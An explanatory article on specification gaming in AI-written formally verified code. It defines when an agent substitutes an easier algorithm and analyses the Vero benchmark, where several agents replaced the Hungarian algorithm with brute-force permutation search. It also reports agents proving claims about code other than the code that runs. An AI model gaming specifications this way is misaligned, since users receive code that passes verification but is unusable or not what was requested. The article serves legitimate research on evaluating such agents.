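# Specification gaming by substitution: AI agents that meet a formal specification with an easier algorithm

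## Specifications, implementations and machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires, with a second program checking every step of the proof. The idea dates to the 1960s, but for most of its history only a small group of experts could do it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often needed three to ten times as much proof as code, and that large ones often took years. Verification has therefore been used mostly for software where a fault could do serious damage, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

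AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent given a specification can write both the program and the proof. It also chooses the algorithm, because a specification usually constrains only the inputs and outputs. If a fast algorithm is hard to reason about, the agent can write a slow, simple one instead, and the proof will still be valid. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Vero*, a benchmark for verified software, that agents did this. Some researchers classify such substitutions as specification gaming, a term older than AI-written proofs.

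### What it means to sort correctly

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, usually as conditions on its inputs and outputs. Specifications are easy to get wrong, even for a task as familiar as sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, smallest number first, a program can meet it by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

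According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, a system that repairs programs by simulated evolution, on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured only whether the output was in order, so GenProg "repaired" the program by making it return an empty list every time.

So the specification needs another condition: the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements, each as many times as before, in whatever order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on verification, combines the two. In words, a function f is a correct sorting algorithm if

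> for every list xs, f(xs) is a permutation of xs and f(xs) is in order.

A specification for sorting numbers needs to require both that the output is in order and that it is a permutation of the input. A program that always returns the empty list would satisfy the first requirement, and one that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the second. Together, the two requirements determine the correct output for every list of numbers.

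An implementation is executable code meant to satisfy a specification. Insertion sort is one implementation of a sorting specification. It sorts everything after the first element, then inserts the first element where it belongs. On the list 3, 1, 2, it starts with 2, inserts 1 to get 1, 2, and then inserts 3 to get 1, 2, 3.

Merge sort instead deals the elements alternately into two piles, sorts each pile by the same method, and merges the piles by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front elements. For [3, 1, 4, 2], the piles are [3, 4] and [1, 2], which merge into [1, 2, 3, 4].

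Insertion sort and merge sort both satisfy the specification, which requires the output to be a permutation of the input and in order, but doesn't restrict how the program sorts or how fast it runs. *Merge Sort, With Specification and Proof of Correctness*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, ends with the theorem that merge sort meets the same definition the textbook used for insertion sort. *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*, in the standard library of the Lean proof system, contains machine-checked theorems that merge sort returns a permutation of its input and that the result is in order.

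### Every input, not a sample

A test runs a sorting program on one list and checks the answer. There are always more possible lists than tests, so testing can typically show that bugs are present but not that they are absent (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*). A proof that the program meets the sorting specification covers every possible list.

The difference matters in ordinary code. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in the binary search that Bloch had written for Java's standard library. The code found the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum. With an array of about a billion elements, that sum could exceed the largest number a Java integer can hold, wrap round to a negative value and crash the program. The bug was in the library for about nine years before it broke someone's software, and the same fault affects merge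 sort. Jon Bentley had published a binary search with the same bug in a well-known programming book, after testing it and proving it correct on paper. The proof treated the midpoint as an ordinary average and overlooked the limit on machine integers.

### Invariants and induction

A proof here is an argument that an implementation satisfies a specification, written in enough detail for a machine to check. Loops make such proofs difficult because a loop may run ten times or ten million, and a single proof has to cover every case.

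For loops the standard tool is the invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. Tan gives a small example, a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. It begins with i = 0 and s = 0, and as long as i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and then adds i to s. The specification requires s to equal n(n + 1)/2 at the end. The invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 at every stage, and the proof takes three checks:

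- Before the loop starts, i and s are both 0, and the formula gives 0.
- If the formula holds before a pass, it holds after it, because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
- When the loop stops, i equals n, and the invariant turns into the specification.

(The last check needs a further small invariant, that i never exceeds n.)

The invariant in that example is almost the answer itself, but in real software it can be hard to find, and programmers get it wrong. TimSort, the main sorting routine in Java's standard library, divides its input into stretches that are already in order and keeps a list of their lengths. Its designers intended each length to be greater than the next one and greater than the sum of the next two. In *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) set out to verify the routine and found that this invariant could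 fail. From the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20, 30, TimSort merges 25 and 20 to get 120, 80, 45, 30. It then checks only the last three lengths, which satisfy the invariant, and stops, although 120 is less than 80 + 45. The programmers had used the invariant to decide how much memory to set aside for the lengths, and on a specially built array of 67,108,864 elements the routine needed more than that and crashed.

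De Gouw and colleagues then repaired the code and proved that the new version always finishes without such a crash. A proof establishes only the specification it was written for, so theirs does not show that the code sorts.

Insertion sort, in the form given above, calls itself on a shorter list instead of using a loop, so the matching proof method is induction. To prove that a property holds for every list, it is enough to prove that it holds for the empty list and that, if it holds for a given list, it still holds after adding one element at the front. These two steps cover every finite list because each can be built from the empty list by adding elements one at a time.

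We can prove by induction that insertion sort returns a permutation of its input. The claim holds for the empty list, which insertion sort returns unchanged. For a list with first element h and remainder t, insertion sort first sorts t and then inserts h. If the claim holds for t, sorting t only rearranges it. Inserting h adds one copy of h and neither drops nor duplicates anything else, so the result is a permutation of the whole list. The proof that the output is in order has the same structure and uses the fact that inserting an element in its place leaves an ordered list ordered. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a programming course, gives both proofs in full, and each takes only a few lines once the facts about insertion are proved.

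### Lean, Dafny and Verus

A verifier is a program that checks a proof mechanically. Three of them come up again and again in work on AI-written proofs.

Lean is an interactive theorem prover. A human or AI user builds a proof with commands called tactics, and a small core program called the kernel checks it. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, but the user must supply much more of the argument than in the other two systems.

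Dafny is a programming language with built-in support for specifications, and it compiles to C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python. The programmer writes conditions and invariants alongside the code, and Dafny passes the resulting logical claims to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove or disprove them automatically.

Verus brings the same approach to Rust, a language for low-level systems software. Dafny's ordinary integers have no maximum, but Rust's machine integers have a fixed size, so Verus proofs have to account for overflow, which Bentley's proof overlooked.

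The choice of verifier changes how hard a task is. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean and gave them to several AI models. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model released in December 2025, solved about 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. But Dafny's automation requires users to trust its solver, which is a very large program, and solvers of this kind have had bugs.

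### What an agent does in a verified-code task

A task gives the agent a specification and leaves gaps for it to fill. In proof-only mode, the implementation is fixed and the agent writes only the proofs. In code-and-proof mode, it writes the implementation as well. Vero offers both modes on the same 43 software projects, all in Lean, and includes a reference implementation for each project, which the agent has to prove correct in proof-only mode.

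Ye and colleagues write each specification as a statement with a placeholder for the implementation. One specification, for a toy bank, requires that creating an account that does not yet exist gives it a balance of zero. In code-and-proof mode, the agent fills the placeholder with its own code, and the verifier checks the statement for that code, whatever it is.

In Bursuc and colleagues' set-up, the model writes code and a proof, and a script checks them for known ways of dodging the verifier, such as Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Then the verifier runs. If anything fails, the model receives the error messages, revises and tries again. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to fifteen rounds of repair for most models, and over those rounds Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny.

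When a proof fails, the agent can fix the proof or change the program. Bursuc and colleagues allowed both. Between attempts, a model could rewrite the implementation to correct a mistake or just to make the proof easier.

### How running time grows

Insertion sort and merge sort give the same answers at different speeds. Computer scientists compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. Insertion sort takes on the order of n² steps at worst, because each new element may have to move past all the earlier ones. Merge sort takes on the order of n log n steps, where log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1.

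The factorial of n, written n!, is far larger than both. It is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It is also the number of ways to arrange n different things, so a program that tries every arrangement needs at least that many steps.

| Growth | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 20 |
| n log n | 33 | 86 |
| n² | 100 | 400 |
| n! | 3,628,800 | 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 |

A sorting program could try the permutations of its input one by one until it finds one in order, and it would satisfy the sorting specification exactly as merge sort does. At a billion permutations per second, trying them all would take less than four milliseconds for 10 items and about 77 years for 20.

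The slower growth of merge sort's running time may not matter for short lists. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, an edition of the same textbook chapter, notes that insertion sort can be faster on small inputs and is easier to prove correct.

### The term "specification gaming"

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), gave the term the definition now in general use. An agent games a specification when it satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what the author intended. In one of the article's examples, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it, which was difficult, the agent flipped it over. This put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

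Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 such cases, mostly from agents that learn by trial and error. They used "specification" broadly, to cover the reward, the training environment and the assumptions behind both. They also noted that the same inventiveness can be welcome. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised human experts and was pivotal in the game. They placed such moves on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and said they had no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

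Researchers have since applied this vocabulary to verified code, where the specification is a formula. Tan trained a model on Dafny tasks with the verifier's result as the reward, and the model's score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan found that some successes exploited weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solution, and calls this "specification hacking". Zhao and colleagues call it "spec gaming" when a model passes the verifier with a trivial or incorrect algorithm.

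## What counts as substituting an easier algorithm

A substitute is a program that gives right answers by an easier method than the task designer intended. It differs from an incorrect program, which can pass the verifier when the specification doesn't rule out its wrong answers.

Searching a sorted list is a small example. In Zhao and colleagues' specification, an algorithm takes a list in ascending order and a target t, and returns a position p such that every element before p is less than t and every element from p onward is at least t. A linear scan meets this specification by checking elements from the left until it reaches one that is at least t. Binary search also meets it, by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain p, and repeating. On a million elements, the scan may need a million comparisons, while binary search needs about twenty.

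The scan is much easier to verify than binary search. A simple induction is enough for the scan, while a proof about binary search involves intervals, index bounds and an invariant that must hold after each halving. In their paper on *P³*, a method for planning a program and its proof together, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use these two algorithms to show why optimizing only for easy proofs is risky.

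### A definition

We can treat a specification S as a predicate on implementations, meaning a statement that is true of some programs and false of others. Ye and colleagues write Vero's specifications in exactly this form. For a single function, Li and colleagues divide S into a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q relating inputs to outputs. S(f) then means:

> for every input x that satisfies P, the program f finishes, and its output f(x) satisfies Q(x, f(x)).

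In the search task, P requires the list to be in order and Q is the condition on the position p.

Let r be the reference implementation and f the program that an agent submits. The agent has substituted an easier algorithm if:

- S(r) is true.
- S(f) is true, and the agent has given a valid proof of it.
- The outputs of f are correct, meaning that the author of the task would accept them.
- f uses a different algorithm from r.
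- S(f) takes less work to prove than S(r).

If r is binary search and f is the linear scan, all five conditions hold. The condition about correct outputs is there because S may be too weak to guarantee them.

Some tasks have no reference implementation but name an algorithm in words. For these, r can be any faithful implementation of the named algorithm. Zhao and colleagues call agreement with such a request "algorithmic fidelity", and they include requests for a certain running time. Other tasks name no algorithm. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents for Lean proofs and covers these tasks as well. It states that the agent writing the code should choose a suitable standard algorithm and avoid a slower implementation whose only advantage is a simpler proof.

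The definition does not depend on the agent's intent. In Vero's code-and-proof mode, the agent does not receive the reference implementation, so it can replace an algorithm it has never seen.

The work a proof takes is hard to measure. The shortest proof is usually unknown, and the effort depends on the verifier and on which lemmas are already in its library. Researchers therefore use rough measures, such as the number of lines in the proof or whether an agent can finish it in a fixed time.

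### The same outputs from different algorithms

The condition that f and r use different algorithms is the hardest to make exact. Comparing outputs does not help, because the linear scan and binary search always return the same result. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which fast methods find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, and a brute-force search gives the same results in more than exponential time. Comparing the text of the programs is too strict, since renaming a variable would then produce a new algorithm.

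An older paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), argues that no suitable rule in between groups programs together exactly when they express the same algorithm. It describes cases in which people can reasonably disagree about whether two programs do. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* does propose rules of this kind, but it also treats the decision as subjective.

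Many cases are still clear. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n for one program and log n for another, almost anyone would say that the algorithms differ. Equal growth doesn't show that two programs use the same algorithm, since quite different sorting algorithms can all take on the order of n log n steps. A difference in growth can also come from the programming language. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, a system that writes and verifies programs with loops and changeable variables, note that an array gives immediate access to any element, while the lists and trees of functional programming do not. A faithful translation of an algorithm into a functional language can therefore be slower than the original. In borderline cases, someone has to read the code and judge whether the algorithms differ.

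### Why tighter conditions on outputs do not help

If an agent can choose its algorithm because the specification leaves too much open, an obvious remedy is to leave less open. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, take this remedy as far as it goes. Djinnlang is a programming language in which a person writes only specifications. An AI model then writes the code and the proofs, and Dafny checks them. The model must also prove that each function's specification is unambiguous:

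> for every input x that satisfies P, and any outputs a and b, if Q(x, a) and Q(x, b) are both true, then a = b.

In words, the specification allows at most one output for each input. A companion condition requires at least one for every valid input, so each valid input has exactly one allowed output.

Zhao and colleagues' search specification is unambiguous. Suppose it allowed two positions, p and a later position q. The element at p would have to be less than t, because it comes before q, and at least t, because the condition on p covers every element from p onward. No element can be both, so the specification allows only one position.

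The sorting specification is also unambiguous for numbers. For other kinds of data, the model must show that the ordering never ties two different elements.

An unambiguous specification determines the result for every input, but not how fast a program must produce it. Henniger and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their tests two verified programs for the same specification differed in speed by a factor of several hundred. Their Sudoku specification requires the solution that comes first in numerical order, because a puzzle may have several. A program could meet it by trying the possible ways of filling the empty cells in that order until one worked. With 50 empty cells, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to fill them.

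No stricter condition on outputs would exclude such a program. If f and r give the same output for every input, any statement that concerns only inputs and outputs is true of f exactly when it is true of r. The strictest such specification requires f(x) = r(x) for every x, and the linear scan satisfies it when r is binary search. Two Lean functions that agree on every input are provably equal, so no predicate in Lean can be true of one and false of the other.

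A tighter specification can exclude a substitute whose outputs differ from the reference's, such as one that returns a different solution when several are equally good. But the agent can then make the same slow algorithm return the required solution, perhaps with a somewhat longer proof.

### Weak and false specifications

Some verified programs are wrong. The longest increasing subsequence problem provides an example. Given a list, we pick elements from left to right, skipping any we like, so that each is greater than the one before. The answer is the largest number of elements we can pick. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, because we can pick 3, 4 and 5, and no valid choice has more elements.

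In the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, the Dafny specification of the longest increasing subsequence problem requires only that the result be at least 0 and at most the length of the list. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program can satisfy it by always returning 0. Their own specification requires that the list have an increasing subsequence of the returned length and none longer.

A program that always returns 0 is not a substitute, because it does not solve the problem. It is also much easier to exclude, since a better specification is enough. The unambiguity condition would have exposed the fault, because the weak specification allows every whole number from 0 to 5 for the list above. (Unambiguity does not guarantee that a specification is right, however. "The result is 0" is unambiguous.)

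Weak specifications are fairly common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak. They wrote that the models had "correctly" given trivial solutions to weak Dafny specifications.

A reference implementation can also violate its own specification. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports how the company's AI prover, Aristotle, performed on Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks. Aristotle proved that 160 of the supplied implementations met their specifications and that 23 did not. One of the 23 finds the k most frequent numbers in a list, but does not always follow the specification's rule for ordering numbers that occur equally often. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2, in which 4 and 1 both occur twice.

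An agent free to write its own code could satisfy that specification with a program that handles ties as required. This would not be substitution, even if the algorithm were new, because S(r) is false and so there is no difficult proof about the reference for the agent to avoid.

No program can satisfy specifications that contradict each other. Ye and colleagues found a contradictory pair in a Vero project that reads Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One required the program to treat "=" as padding, and the other required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, proved that the two were incompatible, and Ye and colleagues corrected the range. Using machine-checked evidence of this kind, they found and repaired 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects.

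### Rewrites and cheating

An agent can make a proof easier without changing the algorithm. Li and colleagues compare two programs that find the largest number in a list. The first calls itself to find the largest number after the first element, then compares that number with the first element. The second goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. The second program is shorter but much harder to prove correct, because its proof needs an invariant that holds for every starting value of the tracked number, and the specification doesn't include a starting value.

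Both programs look at each element once and keep the larger of two numbers, so most programmers would probably call them the same algorithm. Switching between them is a stylistic rewrite. Ye and colleagues made a similar distinction when they searched Vero for substitutions. They read the agents' code and counted a submission only if its algorithm differed from the reference's.

Cheating on the proof also differs from substitution, because it leaves S(f) unproved. An agent might rely on an unproved assumption, change a definition to make the specification easier to satisfy, or run different code from the code the proof is about. Ye and colleagues found a case of the last kind while developing Vero. The code that ran was a real shortest-path algorithm, and its outputs matched the reference's on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proof was about a different function. This is nearly the reverse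 of substitution, where the proof is genuine but the program may be too slow to use.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish cheating from what they call "algorithmic degeneracy", in which a model verifies a simpler version of the requested algorithm. Their example is Union-Find, which tracks which items belong to the same group. Some models left out path compression, a step that speeds up later lookups. The published scores do not separate the two problems. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 56% on the verifier alone and 40% when programs also had to satisfy an AI judge. The judge looked for both cheating and wrong algorithms, so the difference does not measure how often the model substituted an easier algorithm.

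### Hard cases

Calling a library routine can remove most of the proof work. One Vero project asks for a merge sort, and its reference implementation is hand-written. GPT-5.5 instead called the merge sort in Lean's standard library, which is already proved correct. In a project on linked lists, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used the same routine in place of another hand-written definition. It proved all 109 specifications, compared with 81 when it had to use the reference code.

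Ye and colleagues count both as substitutions. GPT-5.5's call is a doubtful example, because the library routine is also a merge sort. The agent saved work by reusing other people's proofs, which is normal in software engineering. A benchmark may still have good reason to forbid this. Zhao and colleagues tell their judge to reject built-in routines because their tasks are meant to test whether a model can verify an algorithm from scratch. A clearer example of substitution would be an agent calling the library's merge sort when the task asked for a different sorting algorithm.

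Copying the specification means using an executable specification, lightly rewritten, as the implementation. This is possible when the specification contains an expression that a computer can run, a flaw that Gloeckle and colleagues call specification leakage. In one of their experiments, the task was to count the numbers in a list that fall below a threshold. The specification contained an expression that does the counting, and the model submitted the same expression as its program, so the proof only had to show that the expression equals itself.

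Whether copying a specification counts as substitution depends on the specification. If it counts items in a single pass, the copy is what a good programmer would write anyway. But Verina's specification of the longest increasing subsequence, which Harmonic reproduces, lists every subsequence, keeps the increasing ones and requires the result to be the greatest of their lengths. Used as a program, it would give correct answers, but it would have to list more than a billion subsequences for a list of 30 numbers, while a standard algorithm needs fewer than a thousand comparisons.

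*CLEVER* (2025), another Lean benchmark, tries to prevent copying by writing its specifications as logical statements that a computer cannot evaluate directly. Gloeckle and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. CLEVER's specification of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, defines the relation between position and value step by step, and this definition is easy to turn back into a recursive program. Bursuc and colleagues expect most specifications to reveal at least the general idea of an implementation, and they leave it to specification writers to produce good ones. Some researchers also test for copied specifications.

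A substitute does not have to be slow. Another of Gloeckle and colleagues' tasks is to add up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. The specification gives a formula:

> 15 × result = n(2n + 1)(24n³ − 12n² − 14n + 7)

For n = 2 the right-hand side is 1,230, so the result is 82, which is 1⁴ + 3⁴. GPT-5 wrote a loop that adds the powers one at a time, and its proof included an algebraic identity that took 82 lines. A program could instead evaluate the formula and divide by 15, which takes a few arithmetic operations for any n. The main remaining step would be to prove that the right-hand side is always divisible by 15, which only requires checking the 15 possible remainders of n when divided by 15. If the loop were the reference implementation, the formula would meet all five conditions for substitution, and it would also be the better program.

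## The assignment problem solved by trying every permutation

The clearest reported substitutions come from Vero, which Ye and colleagues published in August 2026. One of its projects requires a program that finds the lowest-cost way to match workers to jobs. The reference implementation uses a fast algorithm from the 1950s. Three of the four agents studied instead wrote programs that try every possible matching, and proved that these programs always find one with the lowest cost.

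### The experiment

Vero's 43 projects are Lean translations of existing software. Thirteen come from projects written in Dafny, Verus or the older interactive theorem prover Coq, and 30 come from Python libraries. The Python libraries had no formal specifications, so Ye and colleagues wrote them from each library's documentation and tests. The 43 projects range from smart contracts and cryptography to date arithmetic and sorted lists, and together contain 743 functions for an agent to implement and 2,705 specifications.

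The study covered four agents. Two used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, one at the default reasoning effort ("medium") and one at a much higher setting ("xhigh"). The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, both at xhigh. Each agent had 90 minutes per project, during which it could edit files and run Lean. Each agent attempted each project once in each mode, for a total of 344 runs.

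A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. Ye and colleagues chose this strict measure because easy specifications can inflate a partial score. In code-and-proof mode, another reason is that the agent's code may violate an unproved specification.

Before scoring a run, the grader moves the parts that the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project, so the agent gains nothing by weakening a specification. It then rejects any proof that relies on more than Lean's three standard axioms, as it did for 368 specifications across the study. Finally, it screens the agent's definitions for known tricks. A genuine proof about a slow program passes all these checks.

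The table shows how many projects each agent solved, and how many it solved in one mode but not the other.

| Agent | Code-and-proof | Proof-only | Only in code-and-proof | Only in proof-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 27 | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 43 | 13 | 17 |

In 13 cases, then, an agent solved a project only when it could write its own code. Ye and colleagues say they searched the code from all these cases for substitutions, and report at least five, three of them in a project called munkres.

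### The assignment problem

The munkres project is a translation of a Python library by Clapper that solves the assignment problem. There are n workers and n jobs, and each pairing of a worker with a job has a cost. The aim is to give every worker a different job at the lowest total cost. The library's documentation uses these costs as an example:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
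| Worker 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Worker 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The obvious method is to try every permutation of the jobs. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign three jobs to three workers, with total costs of 12, 12, 14, 18, 19 and 23. The lowest cost is 12, and one way to achieve it is to give each worker the job with the same number. Clapper presents code for this method, then explains that the library uses a different one because trying every permutation "does not scale".

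The library uses the Hungarian algorithm, also known as the Munkres algorithm, which takes on the order of n³ steps. The algorithm relies on the fact that subtracting the same amount from every cost in a row or column doesn't change which assignment has the lowest total cost. Every assignment uses exactly one cost from each row and each column, so the subtraction lowers every assignment's total by the same amount.

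In the example, we can subtract 1, 2 and 4 from the three rows, and then 4 and 1 from the first two columns. This leaves:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Worker 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The subtracted amounts add up to 12 and no remaining entry is negative, so every assignment originally cost at least 12. Giving each worker the job with the same number uses only zeros, so it originally cost exactly 12. We therefore know that no assignment is cheaper, without checking the other five.

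The zeros left after the first subtractions often do not allow a complete assignment, and most of the algorithm deals with this case. It marks some zeros as tentative choices, never two in the same row or column. When it cannot mark another, it either rearranges the marks to make room for one more or adjusts the amounts subtracted from the rows and columns. The adjustment creates a new zero and leaves no entry negative.

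### Two proofs of optimality

Vero's reference implementation is a 409-line version of this algorithm. A loop moves the program between six states, and 38 auxiliary definitions keep track of the marks. According to Ye and colleagues, a proof about the result needs an invariant that relates the program's internal state to the optimal assignment at every step. Such an invariant would have to include at least three facts:

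- Each entry in the working table equals the original cost minus one amount for its row and another for its column.
- No entry is negative.
- No two marked zeros share a row or a column.

Once there are n marked zeros, these facts imply that the assignment is optimal, by the argument used for the example. But the agent must also prove that each of the six states preserves these facts, and that the program eventually marks n zeros. A counter stops the loop after a set number of passes, so the proof has to show that the program marks n zeros before the counter runs out.

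GPT-5.5, at both settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 avoided all this work. Each submitted a 164-line program that lists every permutation of the jobs and selects one with the lowest cost. The selecting function goes through the list and holds on to the best permutation so far, replacing it whenever it meets a cheaper one. We can prove by induction on the list that this works. The claim is:

> For every starting permutation b and every list L, the result costs no more than b and no more than any permutation in L.

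If L is empty, the function returns b, and the claim holds. Otherwise, let p be the first permutation in L. The function keeps the cheaper of b and p and continues with the rest of the list. If the claim holds for the rest, the result costs no more than any permutation there and no more than the one the function kept, so it also costs no more than b or p.

The remaining step in the proof is to show that the list contains every permutation. The program builds the list by setting one job aside, listing the permutations of the others, and inserting that job into each of them at every position. Removing the same job from any permutation of all the jobs leaves a permutation of the others, which the program has listed, by induction. Inserting the job back where it was gives the original permutation, so that permutation is in the list too.

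Neither argument involves marks, states or a counter. Ye and colleagues say the program is close to a transcription of the specifications, which require that no other assignment have a lower cost.

With this program, each of the three agents proved all 19 of the project's specifications. With the reference implementation, all four agents proved the same 12, which concern the structure of the result and do not depend on how the program searches. All four failed on the other seven, which are claims about optimality or overall bounds on the cost and would have needed the Hungarian algorithm's invariant. Claude Sonnet 5 proved only 7 of the 19 when it had to write its own code.

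### Ten, fifteen and twenty workers

The number of permutations grows so fast that the program works well for small problems but abruptly becomes unusable as n increases. The table compares the number of permutations with n³, the rate at which the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows, and gives the time needed to check every permutation at a billion per second.

| Workers | n³ | Permutations | Time for all permutations |
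|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.004 seconds |
| 15 | 3,375 | 1,307,674,368,000 | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 8,000 | 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 | 77 years |

A billion permutations per second is optimistic, because the program has to look up and add n costs for each one. Clapper assumes one permutation per millisecond instead. At that rate, a problem with 12 workers would take more than 133 hours to solve, and one with 20 would take more than 77 million years.

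The program would run out of memory before it ran out of time. The selecting function takes the whole list of permutations as its input, and Lean computes a function's inputs before running it. Even at one byte per permutation, the list for 15 workers would take up 1.3 terabytes.

With eight jobs and eight workers, there are only 40,320 permutations to try, so a user might never notice the difference. For larger problems, the program can't replace the library. Ye and colleagues call it exponential and unusable in production. Its running time is worse than exponential, because n! grows faster than any exponential with a fixed base.

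### Sorting with the standard library

The other two substitutions on the list are the calls to Lean's library merge sort mentioned earlier. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) made one in the sequences project, which comes from a collection of Dafny libraries. Claude Sonnet 5 made the other for a function that merges lists in linked_list, a translation of Python teaching code.

Ye and colleagues write that in all five substitutions the agent gains provability and gives up efficiency. For the library sorts, this is doubtful. According to Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Basic*, the library does define merge sort in a simplified form that is easy to reason about and that goes through lists more often than necessary. But this is not the code that runs. Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Impl* contains a faster version, which Lean uses when the program is compiled, along with a proof that the two versions always return the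 same list. (The shortest-path submission that Ye and colleagues rejected as cheating also ran different code from the code in its proof, but it had no proof that the two agreed.)

In the sequences project, the agent replaced one merge sort with another that its developers had already tuned for speed. Nobody has published timings, but the agent's version is probably at least as fast as the reference.

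The linked_list case depends on what the original function did. Merging two sorted lists takes about n steps, while sorting their combined elements from scratch takes on the order of n log n, so replacing a true merge with a sort would make the function somewhat slower. However, *merge_two_lists.py* in TheAlgorithms' Python collection, on which the project is based, also joins the two lists and sorts the result with Python's built-in routine. If the Lean function comes from this file, Claude Sonnet 5's version is close to what the Python programmers wrote.

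### The figure of 250 against 201

Ye and colleagues report that, across the five substitutions, the agents proved all 250 specifications for their own code but only 201 for the reference code.

| Agent and project | Own code | Reference code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), munkres | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium), munkres | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, munkres | 19 | 12 | 7 |
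| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), sequences | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, linked_list | 109 | 81 | 28 |
| Total | 250 | 201 | 49 |

The sequences project adds nothing to the difference, because GPT-5.5 (xhigh) proved all 84 specifications in both modes. If Ye and colleagues read only the solutions whose proof-only counterparts were incomplete, the xhigh run should not be on the list. GPT-5.5 at medium effort would fit that rule, since it proved all 84 with its own code and only 25 with the reference code. But the total for the reference code would then be 142 instead of the published 201, so the published figure must refer to xhigh.

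The list also leaves out a substitution that fits the rule and that Ye and colleagues describe elsewhere in their paper. In the sortedcontainers project, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) replaced binary search with a linear scan and proved 49 specifications instead of 24. If this case replaced the sequences one, the totals would be 215 and 141, a difference of 74. The published figure therefore probably understates how much the agents gained in the cases Ye and colleagues found.

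More than half of the published difference comes from linked_list, which is the least convincing part of the result. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) and Claude Opus 4.8 both proved all 109 specifications about the reference code, so the reference is not especially hard to verify. Ye and colleagues do not report how many of the 28 specifications that Claude Sonnet 5 missed involve sorting. Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to run out of time. Over the whole benchmark, about 78% of the specifications it failed had no proof, so it may never have reached some of the 28.

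The munkres evidence is much stronger. Three agents wrote the same kind of program, and all four failed on the same seven specifications when they had to use the reference. Those seven are the ones the substitution makes easier. However, two of the three agents are the same model at different settings, so they are not fully independent.

### How often agents substituted

At least five of the 39 solved code-and-proof runs, or about 13%, involved substitution. There may be more, because by the rule Ye and colleagues describe, they would have read only 13 of the 39 solutions. The other 26 came from agents that also solved the same project with the reference code, and such agents can still substitute, as GPT-5.5 did in the sequences project. The audit also did not cover the 133 code-and-proof runs that left some specifications unproved.

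Among the 13 cases that fit the rule, the paper describes five substitutions: three in munkres, one in linked_list and one in sortedcontainers. Some of the other eight may be due more to chance than to the freedom to write code. In a project on arithmetic, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) proved all 191 specifications with its own code and 189 with the reference code. In a project on intervals, it proved 56 with its own code and 55 with the reference code. Each combination of agent, project and mode was run only once, so differences this small are weak evidence of an effect.

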